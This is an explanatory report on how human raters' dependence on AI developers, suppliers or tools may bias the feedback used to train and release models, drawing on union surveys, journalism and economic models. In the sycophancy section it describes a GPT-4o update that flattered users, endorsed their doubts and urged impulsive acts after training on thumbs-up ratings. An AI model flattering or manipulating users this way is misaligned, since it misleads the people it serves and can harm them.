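# Human raters who depend on the AI systems they rate, and how this affects their feedback

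## Who rates AI systems, and what does it mean to depend on them?

Companies that build AI systems rely on raters, people who judge what those systems produce. Some raters are contractors who score chatbot replies for an hourly wage, and some are experts in a field such as medicine or programming. Others are company employees, users of the product, or outside evaluators who examine a system before its release. Developers use the ratings to train their models, compare versions, and decide whether a version is fit to release.

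Many raters also have a stake in the system they rate or in whoever controls it, which this report calls dependence. They may need the pay, hope for more work, value their standing or early access, or rely on the tool itself. A rater with something to lose may say a system is better than she privately thinks it is, and the developer may then train or release a model based on that false report. This is plausible, but few researchers have tested it directly on people who rate AI, and much of the argument relies on theory and on how people behave in other occupations.

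### From the rater's screen to the trained model

Most training feedback is a pairwise preference, in which the rater sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, that developers ask people because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but people can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can write a good one. Raters often also record how strong the preference is, say on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, which rules out ties. Developers commonly discard the strength before training and keep only which response won.

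An absolute rating scores one response on its own, for instance from 1 to 5. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in a chatbot are the crudest version and the one most people have seen. On paid projects, raters usually get written criteria for a good response and may have to write a critique.

*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes one such project, in which hundreds of contractors review real ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI. The contractor picks a task from a dashboard, reads a user's prompt with the username removed, and sums up what the user seems to want. According to Punto Informatico's *Le conversazioni con ChatGPT non sono segrete*, the contractor then reviews four replies and has to note at least three points that match or breach the behaviour OpenAI expects. The contractor scores each reply from 1 (unacceptable) to 7 (hard to improve) and justifies the score in writing.

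Suppose a contractor gives a 6 to a reply that answers plainly and a 3 to one that opens by praising the question. Lambert describes a simple way to turn such scores into training data, which is to pair the top-scoring reply with a lower-scoring one. The pair then records only that the plain reply was better than the one that praised the question.

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes what happens next to such a statement. If several people rated the same replies, the developer combines their ratings, perhaps by majority vote. The developer then trains a reward model, which learns from many human ratings to predict which responses people prefer and can score any response. In the last step, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the language model to make high-scoring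 responses more likely. A penalty usually keeps the language model from changing too much from its starting point. Some methods, such as direct preference optimisation, skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons.

So the contractor never sees most of the replies that her choice affects. If raters keep preferring plain replies, the reward model will tend to score plainness highly on prompts that no human has rated. This lets a limited amount of human feedback influence many replies, but it could also spread an error that raters share.

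The question format probably affects how much a rater's dependence on the developer can bias her feedback. Developers prefer to collect comparisons between responses from their own current family of models, because training works better that way. Wanting to please the developer therefore gives a contractor no reason to favor either response, since the developer's models wrote both. If she instead scores each response out of seven, she could try to please the developer by raising every score.

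Some ratings inform decisions about releasing a model without ever passing through a reward model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company vets an update to ChatGPT. Experienced staff spend time with the model in what they informally call "vibe checks". For bigger or riskier releases, people inside and outside the company also try to make the model misbehave. A small number of users then get the new version, and OpenAI looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their side-by-side preferences and how they use it. Lenient judgments could distort the release decision even if no model is ever trained on them.

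### What raters stand to lose, and to whom

Contractors have the most obvious stake, because they could lose this week's pay and the next assignment. Project Lily reportedly pays over $50 an hour, which Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* calls a high rate for fairly simple work. The categories of contractor and expert overlap, since Mercor, which pays the Lily raters, calls its contractors experts. What an expert could lose depends a good deal on the alternatives. A lawyer with a full practice to go back to can risk annoying a client, while one who has left practice for rating work perhaps cannot.

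Employees who test their company's AI system depend on the company for their salaries and promotions, and on the goodwill of the colleagues who built the system. They sometimes criticize it anyway. Before OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025, some of its expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company released the update because the users who had tried it seemed to like it, then began withdrawing it within days. Some of the people with the most obvious stake had voiced doubts, but the company based its decision on ratings from users, who had no job to protect. This is a single case reported by OpenAI itself, and it can't show how many testers had doubts and kept quiet.

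Users aren't paid to rate, but they may fear that complaints will lead the developer to change or withdraw a tool they like. Rating can also reduce their privacy. In *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You*, Christakis (2026) found that with at least two providers, a single click on thumbs up or thumbs down allows the whole conversation to be used for training, even if the user had opted out. Because this applies to both ratings, it should discourage rating without biasing it toward praise or complaint.

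An outside evaluator needs access to systems that the public can't yet use, and often hopes to be hired again. The developer controls that access and frequently the decision to rehire.

A devoted user depends on the AI system, employees and outside evaluators depend on the developer, and most contractors depend on a labour supplier between them and the developer. Casilli (2025), in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*, quotes a newspaper investigation which found thousands of people rating Google's AI products through GlobalLogic, a company owned by Hitachi, while Google bought similar services from Accenture and, earlier, Appen. On Project Lily, one agency recruits the raters and another firm pays them. The person who can end such a rater's work is likely to be a manager at the supplier, who needs to deliver data that the client will accept and may not much care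 whether the chatbot gets good ratings.

Raters can also depend on a project continuing. According to Lambert, a typical contract for preference data might run for six weeks, after which the work stops unless the developer buys more. Meta stopped working with Mercor in April 2026 after a data leak at the firm. Any Mercor contractor on a Meta project would have lost that work regardless of her ratings.

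These dependencies can influence ratings in different ways, as in Project Lily. Its guides direct contractors to make ChatGPT less flattering and to stop it from passing itself off as a person. Contractors look for patronising tones, surplus emojis, and claims to personal experience, such as a reply that begins "as a chef". Because OpenAI is paying for criticism, a contractor who gave every response a seven would look careless to whoever checks the work, and if every rater did the same, OpenAI would have little reason to continue the project. Contractors who want to keep the job therefore have a reason to find faults, and conceivably to invent them. The same contractor may also use ChatGPT every evening and be fond of it, which would encourage more lenient ratings.

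This is an inference from the job's tasks. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) describes dismissals for using AI to do the rating, not for giving marks that were too high or too low. Still, the example shows why dependence and approval pressure need separate names. Approval pressure is the loss a rater expects from giving the unwelcome judgment instead of the welcome one, which is sometimes a complaint. Leniency means rating a system higher than one privately thinks it deserves. Conformity means giving the rating, high or low, that a reviewer, an answer key or the other raters are expected to give. A Lily contractor looks more exposed to conformity than to leniency.

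People on the same project can also have different stakes. *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (2025) describes a project in which outside workers were paid per conversation, while in-house staff were paid hourly and also reviewed the outsiders' work. The in-house reviewers may have preferred their own conversations, a bias unrelated to pleasing or displeasing a model's maker.

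### Who is flattering whom

Sycophancy is a model's habit of telling people what they want to hear. It is easy to confuse with leniency, where a rater rates a model more generously than it deserves, because both produce high marks.

The GPT-4o update made the model sycophantic. It praised users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI initially attributed this to a combination of changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes favour the more agreeable response, and the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Honest ratings can have this effect, because a user who enjoys a compliment and clicks the thumbs-up is reporting what she feels.

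A lenient rater, by contrast, sees the fault but still rates the response higher than it deserves. Job security might help a frightened contractor rate honestly, but it wouldn't change the ratings of one who sincerely likes flattery. Lambert passes on an open question, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, about whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the replies. Having someone else judge could reduce sycophancy, because the reply isn't flattering that person, but it wouldn't help if that person were worried about her contract. A user who has come to rely on a flattering model may be swayed by both the flattery and her dependence, and a thumbs-up doesn't show how much each contributed.

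### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

High-quality feedback is close to what raters would honestly report if asked the question the developer means to ask. That question varies between developers. Coyne contrasts two projects from 2022. OpenAI's researchers wanted raters to stand in for them, and used 75% agreement with their own judgments as a soft cut-off when choosing raters. Anthropic's researchers mostly let raters decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. Although raters were supposed to agree with the researchers on the first project, and doing so would have spoiled the data on the second, leniency is an error on both.

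Errors in ratings can be random or systematic. Random error comes from slips, tiredness and careless clicks. It is as likely to go one way as the other, so it largely averages out over many ratings. Systematic error goes in one direction, so collecting more ratings does not remove it and only makes the developer more confident in the wrong answer.

One contractor who had worked for several AI companies told Cox that they sometimes chose a response at random and sometimes deliberately chose the worst one. Random choices favour the better response about as often as the worse one, so they weaken the signal without reversing it, while deliberately bad choices push it in the wrong direction. The contractor doubted that this made much difference with hundreds of other people rating. That seems right for one person acting alone, but many raters who lean the same way for the same reason can distort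 the feedback.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) works through an example involving stress rather than dependence, but the arithmetic is the same for any bias that raters share. If one rating in ten comes from people whose circumstances make them ten percentage points more likely to favour a certain kind of response, the overall preference for it rises by one percentage point, however many ratings are collected. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. Dependence could plausibly create such a shared bias, because thousands of contractors can work for one supplier under the same rules.

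There is some evidence that errors in real ratings don't cancel out. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined two sets of human feedback and removed the raters who had answered most inconsistently. The majority judgment on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings shifted by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Removing a few people will always flip some close votes, but they also found that the inconsistency leaned in a particular direction, which pure noise would not do. However, they were studying people who lack settled opinions, not people who are afraid of losing work.

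Ratings can also be biased when raters have nothing at stake. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a preference for longer answers and a preference for fluent answers even when they are wrong. Biased ratings alone therefore don't show that raters are dependent, and a proper test would have to change what raters stand to lose while keeping the responses the same.

Three questions remain. The first is whether dependence biases ratings at all, and if so, whether it biases them toward approval or toward whatever the people paying want to hear. The second is whether such a bias reaches the trained model, since a rater's wish to please the developer may not affect a choice between two of the developer's own responses. The third is whether making raters easy to replace helps. If each task goes to the next person in a pool, raters can't lose work over a verdict. But a supplier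 with many applicants can also drop a rater for any verdict it dislikes.

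## What decides whether a paid rater keeps the work?

Paid raters can lose work for being slow, failing quality checks, or using AI to do the rating, or because a client cancels a project. Union researchers and journalists have described many such losses since 2025, but apparently none in which a company dropped a rater for judging a model too harshly. So the fear of losing work may well make raters hurried, or anxious to agree with a reviewer, without making their ratings more lenient.

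Much of the evidence from the United States comes from AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. The Alphabet Workers Union (AWU) organises people who work for Google's parent company and its suppliers, and is part of the Communications Workers of America (CWA). TechEquity is an advocacy group. Between April and July 2025, the two groups surveyed 160 data workers and interviewed 15 of them for about an hour each. The respondents worked for 28 suppliers, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize. Their jobs included rating search results and chatbot replies, but the sample also includes content moderators and writers.

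The sample wasn't random, since the researchers tested the questions on union members and then spread the survey through social media and worker networks. TechEquity and AWU-CWA's *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey* form listed support for organisations building worker power among its aims, and people with a grievance were probably more likely to fill it in. The published figures don't always agree. The share of respondents who had gone through a suspension appears as both "nearly a quarter" and 31%. The percentages describe these 160 people and may not hold for raters in general.

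### Getting the work, and needing it

A rater may know little about the job when she applies. In the newspaper investigation that Casilli reproduces, a recruiter messaged Rachael Sawyer, a technical writer in Texas, in spring 2024 about a vaguely titled writing job, and she ended up rating Google's AI. Some platforms require applicants to pass a test first. In the union survey, 53% of respondents said they were not paid for the time these tests took, and one who had worked on several platforms said a person could pass and still receive no tasks.

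How a rater loses work depends on the kind of supplier. SOMO, a Dutch research centre that studies multinational companies, distinguishes outsourcing firms such as Telus Digital and Sama, which typically employ or contract their workers, from crowdwork platforms such as Mercor and Scale AI, where a large online pool of workers takes work by the project or task. An outsourcing firm has to dismiss a rater to drop her, but a platform can simply stop offering her tasks.

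Some raters find the work convenient. Eliza Partika, a freelance journalist in California, told Nieman Lab that she could return to Outlier, Scale AI's platform, whenever she liked. Most of her projects paid $17 to $20 an hour, and she mostly worked in half-hour blocks, rating anonymised chats against a rubric. Other raters have fewer choices. The Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* describes Khaleda Khan, a Canadian graduate who looked for entry-level media work for four to five months before she joined xAI to train its chatbot, Grok.

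The workers in the union survey earned far less than the $50 an hour reported for Project Lily. Their median wage was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or about $22,600 a year. A quarter relied on public assistance, and 45% had no other job. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% of respondents were paid for that time.

Some of them would also lose more than the wage. Thirty-four percent reported a disability, and several interviewees said they could only work from home because of illness or caring for family. One contractor on Google projects had caught Covid three times in an on-campus job, with worse lasting symptoms each time, before going back to online work. For someone in her position, the next best job may be much worse, so even a small risk of dismissal could matter.

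### Disagreeing with a reviewer

Suppliers check ratings in several ways. A Telus rater described a weekly score based on quality-control tasks. These sound like gold questions, which have answers fixed in advance and are mixed into the ordinary work. A GlobalLogic worker in Texas said the company expected 97% accuracy, although its written guidance didn't cover the range of AI responses raters saw every day. On OpenAI's projects, some contractors review other contractors' work. According to Tom's Hardware, one Project Lily contractor complained that the guidelines kept changing and often contradicted themselves.

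Only 14% of the survey's respondents thought their employer had made the metrics for staying in good standing completely clear, while 36% called them very unclear. Workers on several platforms said a reviewer could reject a task without explaining what was wrong with it.

A former Outlier worker gave AWU-CWA and TechEquity the clearest example of a rater being penalized for disagreeing with a reviewer. The worker was an expert in business, and a reviewer without that expertise marked them down for a judgment that may well have been right. The worker could appeal, but appeals took a lot of effort for managers, who often recommended doing more tasks to raise the average score instead. It isn't clear whether the lower score led to any loss of work, but a rater who had been through this a few times could reasonably start guessing what the reviewer would say.

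Nothing in the example suggests that the reviewer wanted a higher mark for the model. A reviewer can fault a rater for being too generous as easily as for being too strict, depending on the guidelines and the reviewer's own taste.

Suspensions are harder to interpret. Automated systems often flag workers who miss a target, and the supplier may then suspend them until they pass another test. Of the workers who had been suspended, 88% received no pay during the suspension. One former Outlier worker logged in to find a suspension for "violating community guidelines", wrote to support, and received what looked like a template reply. Three months later a friendly manager had the account restored, and the worker concluded that an automatic flag had caused the suspension. Krista Pawloski, who works on Amazon's crowdwork marketplace, Mechanical Turk, said that the platform never tells workers why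 it has suspended them and justifies this as a way to stop scammers.

### Being too slow

Time limits came up repeatedly in the interviews. About 69% of respondents had to meet an average estimated time for each task, and more than half of those thought the limit was often too short to do the task accurately. One contractor on Google projects called the limit "the almighty driver", especially during layoffs. Another recalled a meeting in which the man running the rating projects warned that they would have no jobs unless they got their times down, because the supplier had not yet secured the project.

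On some tasks, going over the time limit directly costs workers money. A Telus worker described having five minutes to check a YouTube video for rule violations, even if the video was three hours long, and getting no pay for extra time. On some Outlier projects, a task expired after an hour, and a worker who hadn't finished got no pay for that hour.

This could plausibly raise ratings without anyone wanting to please the developer. Finding the error in a fluent but false chatbot answer takes time, so a rater who spends little time on it may miss the error and give the answer a high mark. In the data, that mark would look just like leniency, even though the rater believes the answer is good. Nobody has measured how large this effect is among these workers.

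Raters can sometimes protect themselves by skipping a task or passing it on. More than 60% of raters with time limits did so at least occasionally because the limit was too short, and about a third did so often every week. Google had encouraged raters to skip responses that called for expertise they lacked, but in late 2024 it began asking them to rate the parts they understood.

A former Outlier worker had a financial reason to judge a model harshly. The work was adversarial probing, which means trying to provoke a model into misbehaving. The task allowed two hours, and a worker who failed to break the model in that time earned nothing. Someone with ten minutes left and two hours' pay at stake would be tempted to count a borderline reply as a failure. Here the client pays for evidence that the model misbehaved, so the pressure to get work approved falls on workers who find that it behaved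 well.

### Using AI to do the rating

Using AI is the best-documented reason for removal from OpenAI's projects. Cox spoke to three contractors who worked on various OpenAI projects, some of which can involve more than ten thousand people. All three said reviewers may not use AI, and two said people had been removed for it. One called it "pretty much the one thing that will get you kicked off ASAP".

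Reviewers have to spot contractors' AI use without detection software, which an internal guide calls unreliable and forbids. They may not use AI themselves, even for grammar or translation. They look for repeated words, AI-style punctuation and suspiciously fast work, and judge the overall pattern instead of any one clue. They may not tell a contractor what made them suspicious, since that would help people hide their AI use.

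The rule makes sense as a way to catch cheats, but an honest rater whose writing is stilted has little to appeal against. It also makes working fast risky, whereas on the projects with time limits the risk is in working slowly.

One contractor admitted to Cox that they had used AI, and shared what they said was a termination letter citing problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor, which had hired two of the people Cox spoke to, said that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*, OpenAI gave no detailed public reply.

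Cox's sources were anonymous because their employers didn't allow them to speak to the press. Outsiders can't check their employment histories or ratings, and three people can't represent a workforce of thousands. But Mercor's statement and the internal documents support them on this point. It's still unclear how many people Mercor has removed, and whether AI use is really the main reason.

Suppliers have different rules on whether raters may consult AI, so the same habit could get one rater fired and help another keep up with her quota. Andrew Lauzon, a union member who rated Google's AI at GlobalLogic, said in a video interview quoted by AWU-CWA and TechEquity that managers told raters to ask Gemini, Google's own model, when they didn't know something, because checking it independently could take an hour. If the model gets a fact wrong both in the response and in the check, the rater will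 approve the error without knowing it.

### Speaking out

GlobalLogic managed around 1,800 employees who did rating, labelling and training work for Google's AI products. In February 2025 the Alphabet Workers Union filed a complaint against the company with the US National Labor Relations Board, the agency that enforces workers' right to act together. The union said that GlobalLogic had fired Ricardo Levario, who led a team of senior raters, for starting conversations about wages (Eidelson 2025, *Alphabet AI workers were illegally silenced about pay, complaint alleges*).

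Levario said he had circulated a union survey about pay and working conditions. By his account, managers then introduced a new policy on the company's internal social channels, deleted posts about working conditions, and fired him for breaking the policy. The union shared a recording in which a manager urges staff to post memes but to avoid content that "feels negative" to others. Google replied that Hitachi, which owns GlobalLogic, employed the workers and was responsible for their conditions. Google also said it audits its suppliers against a code of conduct. GlobalLogic did not immediately comment. These were the union's allegations when it filed the complaint, and the board had made no finding on them.

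According to The Nation (2025), hundreds of GlobalLogic workers also lost their jobs in the first months of 2025. TechSpot's *Over 4,500 Google workers demand layoff protections* reports that in 2025 Google dismissed without warning more than 200 contractors who worked on its AI products. TechSpot doesn't name the supplier, so the two figures may overlap or refer to different groups. It places the dismissals "amid disputes over pay and working conditions" but doesn't say the disputes caused them.

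If the union is right, Levario lost his job for talking about pay, not for anything he said about Gemini. The union argued that his dismissal discouraged colleagues from exercising their legal rights. Some of them may also have become more careful about criticising Gemini, but neither the complaint nor Levario claimed this.

Other workers describe a more general fear of complaining. A rater in Texas with post-traumatic stress disorder told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that disturbing material made the condition worse, and that the worst part was having to keep quiet or risk dismissal at any moment. Confidentiality agreements also stop workers from describing their experience to other employers, which makes it harder to leave, and make it risky to tell a journalist or researcher why a job ended.

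Secrecy can also hide what the work is for. One Mechanical Turk worker labelled satellite images without knowing what they were for. A rater who doesn't know whose model she is rating can't try to please its maker, although she can still try to please the reviewer. But many raters do know, including those who work on ChatGPT and Google's products.

### When the client leaves

The largest loss of work came from a client's decision to end a contract, not from individual performance. On 16 April 2026 Sama, an outsourcing firm based in San Francisco with offices in Nairobi, announced that it was making more than 1,000 workers redundant after Meta gave notice that it would end its contract in Nairobi. Arends (2026), in *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers*, interviewed one of them, a Kenyan woman she calls Grace. Sama's staff trained Meta's AI systems, including the one in its Ray-Ban glasses.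 Training includes work other than rating, and Arends doesn't say how many of the staff rated the systems' outputs.

Grace had worked for Sama for over a decade and earned about $230 a month before tax. Her shift ran from ten in the evening until six in the morning, and she clocked in with a biometric check. Sama's software monitored her attendance, and Meta's recorded her productivity and bathroom breaks. In February a Swedish newspaper revealed that Meta's glasses were capturing intimate footage of people. Grace said Meta emptied the work queues around midnight that day. Managers then tried to find out who had talked to the journalists, and staff later heard that Sama had lost the contract because of the exposé.

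Sama said in a press release that it had complied with Kenyan employment law and was supporting the people affected. Neither Sama nor Meta replied to Arends, so the account of the leak hunt and of why Meta left comes from workers repeating what managers told them. If that account is accurate, more than a thousand people lost their jobs because someone had embarrassed the client in public. A worker might conclude that she should avoid reporters, but she would have little reason to rate the glasses more kindly in a queue that only Sama and Meta could see.

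Projects can also close and reopen at lower pay. A Mercor contractor told Business Insider about moving from a project called Musen to one called Nova, which had the same tasks but paid $5 less an hour. The contractor said workers had wanted to boycott the new project but couldn't afford to. Another Mercor worker saw a project shut down and a similar one replace it at $10 less.

Rating well doesn't seem to protect raters much from losing the work. One rater with a doctorate said in the union interviews that layoffs were random, regardless of the quality of people's work, and that some people who had been promised raises were laid off first. If raters generally believe that, they have less reason to skew their ratings, though they may also stop rating carefully.

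### Harsh ratings

Some workers who spoke to AWU-CWA and TechEquity had a low opinion of the models. One at GlobalLogic thought the companies shouldn't be releasing them to the public yet. Another had recently seen a model recommend ginkgo for tardive dyskinesia, a disorder of involuntary movements, and called the recommendation completely false. Neither said a supplier had objected to low marks.

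Tahlia Kirk, a technical writer whom Accenture assigned to Google projects, described the nearest thing to a penalty for criticising a model. Her team used the client's AI tool, and when errors turned up, the client wanted the writers to prove that the tool had introduced them, which meant combing through old versions of the text. She estimated that complaints about errors took up a quarter of their day. Accepting the blame would often have been easier. But Kirk was a writer rather than a rater, and although the complaints took up her time, she did not lose her job over them.

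The absence of reported cases is only weak evidence that raters can give harsh marks without losing work. The union researchers published no survey question about this. A supplier that objected to harsh marks could record the problem as low accuracy, and the rater would see the same unexplained suspension as other suspended raters. A supplier could settle this by comparing the ratings of people it dropped with those of people it kept on the same tasks, but none appears to have published such a comparison.

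Raters could also feel approval pressure even if no supplier ever punished a harsh verdict, because the pressure depends on what they expect. Someone who loses three months' pay without learning why might guess that the marks she gave were too low, or too high, or that she had worked too fast. The union researchers didn't ask which guesses raters make.

### Training a replacement, and choosing the worst answer

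Many raters also suspect the work will eventually make them unnecessary. In the union survey, 52% believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs, and 36% believed they were training it to replace their own. One worker on Google projects had rated how well AI could rate AI. A contractor on a project that taught ChatGPT about specialist fields such as farming and aviation told Business Insider that everyone knew they were "basically training AI to replace us" (*Inside the OpenAI project where freelancers train ChatGPT*, 2026). But a senior rater on Google projects thought AI could never truly replace her skills, and pointed to projections that it would create more jobs than it eliminated.

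A rater who expects a good model to end her job has a reason to mark it down, but her ratings alone can hardly delay it, and she would risk failing the checks. Kirk doubted that a model's poor quality would protect anyone's job. Her team had felt safe because the AI tool didn't check all 400 of their style rules, but then the company began cutting the rules to around 200. There is no evidence that fear of being replaced has changed anyone's ratings.

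At least one contractor says they gave bad ratings on purpose. They told Cox that they sometimes picked the worst response to sabotage the training. They had felt guilty about this kind of work at first, and later said it felt like "getting paid to make AI worse".

The contractor depended on AI companies for pay but did the opposite of flattering their models. Needing the money evidently didn't make this person care about the product or want to please its maker. But this is a single anonymous account, and there is no way to confirm that the bad ratings happened or how many there were. The contractor also didn't claim that anyone had caught them.

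Consistent sabotage should be easy to spot. Suppose a gold question asks which of two responses is better. A rater who answers at random will match the key about half the time, while one who always picks the worse response will almost never match it. Reliably picking the worse response also takes as much attention as picking the better one. A rater who did this only occasionally, and otherwise rated honestly or carelessly, would look much like an ordinary rater whose accuracy had temporarily dropped.

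## Why would a dependent rater report something other than an honest judgment?

A rater who fears for her job may misreport even if nobody has asked her to rate the model leniently. She only has to think that her next assignment depends on how someone judges her answer. Economists have modeled several ways this can happen, mostly for office workers, stock analysts and policy advisers. Their models describe what a calculating person would do under certain assumptions. Applying them to people who rate AI is an inference that apparently nobody has tested.

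### Guessing what the reviewer thinks

Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, models a firm that has to judge its workers subjectively. In the model, as the Overcoming Bias blog post *Why Yes Men* explains it, a boss wants to know some number, such as the best value for part of a design. An employee can estimate it, and the harder he works, the more accurate his estimate. The boss has a rougher estimate of her own. If nobody will ever learn the true number, she can judge his effort only by how close his estimate is to hers, so she pays him more the closer it is.

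Paying an employee to match his boss's estimate works well if he knows nothing about that estimate. His best guess at her number is then the same as his best guess at the true one, so he has no reason to report anything else. Once he has a hint of what she thinks, the two guesses differ, and his pay depends on his guess at her number. He moves his report toward her opinion, and she mistakes part of her own view for independent advice.

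Suppose a rater thinks a chatbot reply deserves a 3 out of 7, but expects from earlier feedback that the reviewer will give it a 5. If the supplier scores her on how closely her ratings match the reviewer's, she will enter a 5. She may have no wish to please the company that built the chatbot, and she would just as readily enter a 2 if she expected the reviewer to dislike the reply.

In Prendergast's account, workers want to conform to the boss's views because the firm pays for performance to motivate them. If the firm stops paying for performance, workers no longer have that reason to guess at the boss's views, but they also have less reason to make an effort. Prendergast shows that firms may still do best to give up incentive pay for the sake of honesty. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, reply that a well-designed contract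 can secure both effort and honesty. However, a contract that works in a model may be hard to write for a pool of raters.

Overcoming Bias also doubts that the model fits real offices. A boss who wanted independent estimates would hide her opinion until the last moment, yet bosses with yes-men usually make their opinions obvious. One explanation in the post is that these bosses have bosses too, and look incompetent if their own staff disagree with them. In rating work, the preferred answers seem to be partly hidden and partly revealed. Suppliers have good reason to hide the answers to gold questions, but the guidelines and corrections they give raters reveal what reviewers like. On OpenAI's projects, where some contractors review others, a reviewer may worry about how his own marks look to the person above him.

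A rater who follows the developer's guidelines when they conflict with her own taste is still answering honestly. She misreports only if she enters a different rating from the one she thinks the guidelines call for, such as a 5 instead of a 3 because she expects the reviewer to give a 5.

The pressure probably varies with the kind of question. In *Yes-Men in Tournaments*, Nyman and Cummins model employees who compete for promotion and find that they become yes-men when the supervisor starts with a strong opinion and little information arrives afterwards. By that reasoning, a rater should find it easier to disagree about whether a piece of code runs, which anyone can test, than about whether a reply sounds warm.

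### Trying to look able

*Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) shows that people often don't report honestly even when the truth will later come out. In its model, an expert who cares only about looking able privately receives a signal (some evidence about the state of the world) and sends a report to an evaluator. The evaluator later learns the truth, compares it with the report and revises her opinion of the expert's ability. More able experts receive more informative signals, but in the basic version neither the expert nor the evaluator knows how able the expert is.

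In the simplest case, a reply is either sound or faulty, and so is the rater's impression of it. Suppose that 80 of every 100 replies from a chatbot are sound and 20 are faulty, and that a rater's impression is right 70% of the time. She will correctly suspect 14 of the faulty replies and wrongly suspect 24 of the sound ones. When a reply seems faulty to her, the chance that it really is faulty is 14 in 38, or about 37%, so if she wants to be right when the truth comes out, she should call it sound. At 70% accuracy, she does best by reporting her impression honestly only if between 30% and 70% of replies are sound, because outside that range what everyone already expects outweighs her own impression.

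A dependent rater may believe her own report, because the reply probably is sound. But the developer was paying for her impression, which she left out, so a reviewer who understands her reasoning learns nothing from the report.

Real signals usually come in degrees, and Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that complete honesty is then impossible in all but special cases. An expert with an unusual signal fears that an extreme report will look like the product of bad information, so in their main examples experts shift their reports toward what people expected beforehand. Sometimes experts can credibly convey only whether their signal was above or below that expectation. A seven-point scale would then carry little more information than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

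This bias would lead raters to score a model too high if it has a good reputation and too low if it has a bad one. An expert who knows her own ability may even exaggerate her opinion, because more capable people tend to hold more extreme views and she wants to look capable.

*Looking into Crystal Balls*, by Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, tested the theory in a laboratory. As the theory predicts, people reported more truthfully when the state of the world was more uncertain and when evaluators assumed that reports were truthful. The experiment also produced two patterns that the standard theory doesn't predict. The theory seems to predict the broad tendency correctly, at least for people playing a game with a known structure, which is much simpler than judging a chatbot.

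### Trying to look unbiased

An adviser may also worry about seeming to have an agenda. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) begins with a social scientist who isn't racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a bad way to fight racism. If she says so to a policy maker, he may suspect her of racism and discount her advice on other subjects. She therefore has a reason to recommend a policy she thinks is mistaken.

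In the formal model, an adviser counsels a decision maker on a question with two equally likely answers, 0 and 1. Her evidence is right more often than not but never certain. A good adviser wants the same thing as the decision maker, while a biased one always pushes him toward 1, and he doesn't know which kind he has. He acts on the advice, learns the right answer, revises his opinion of the adviser and then consults her again on a new question.

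Biased advisers say 1 more often than good ones, so saying 1 makes any adviser look worse, even if she turns out to be right. Suppose the evidence is right three times in four, the decision maker thinks the adviser is as likely to be good as biased, and biased advisers always say 1. Morris's formulas then give these results:

| What the adviser says | What turns out to be true | Chance she is good, in the decision maker's eyes |
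|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | | 50% |
| 1 | 1 | about 43% |
| 1 | 0 | 20% |
| 0 | either | 100% |

A good adviser whose evidence points to 1 has to choose between helping now and being believed later. If the later decision is sufficiently more important than the present one, her first report conveys no information. Morris points out that this adviser need not care about money or status; she may only want people to listen to her next time. A wish to be rehired would have the same effect.

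Under this model, the direction of a rater's bias would depend on what the people in charge suspect. If a supplier suspects raters of approving everything to finish quickly, an honest rater has a reason to find faults. If it suspects them of resenting AI, an honest rater has a reason to be generous. The second suspicion is plausible, given how many in the union survey thought they were training their own replacements. An outside evaluator whom a developer regards as hostile might soften a fair criticism so that the developer keeps listening.

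If the decision maker suspects bias in both directions and there are more than two possible answers, Morris expects reports to cluster in the middle. On Project Lily's scale, that might mean many fours. *Careerist experts and political incorrectness* (Chen and Ishida, 2015) identifies cases where unbiased experts deliberately take the unpopular side to protect their reputations.

Two assumptions in Morris's model limit how far it applies. The first is that the adviser can't prove what she saw. This fits a rater who finds a reply patronising, but not one who finds an invented court case, because she can point to it. The second is that the decision maker understands the adviser's incentives and allows for them, so he ends up less informed but not misled on average. If a developer instead takes ratings at face value, the bias stays in the data.

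### What one honest answer costs

None of these models gives a figure for how strongly a particular rater feels the pressure. A rough formula for a single item is:

**approval pressure = (extra chance of being marked wrong for the honest answer) × (chance of removal if marked wrong) × (job premium)**

The job premium is how much more the work is worth to the rater than her next best option. If she could immediately find an equally good job, the premium would be zero, and the threat of removal would not influence her.

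Suppose a rater thinks a reviewer would mark her honest answer wrong 25% of the time and the answer the reviewer expects only 5% of the time. Honesty then adds 0.2 to her chance of a bad mark, and each bad mark carries a 2% chance of losing her job. She would need ten weeks to find a similar job and would be $300 a week worse off until then, a loss of $3,000. The pressure to lie on this item is therefore 0.2 × 0.02 × $3,000, or $12. She will lie if telling the truth is worth less than $12 to her.

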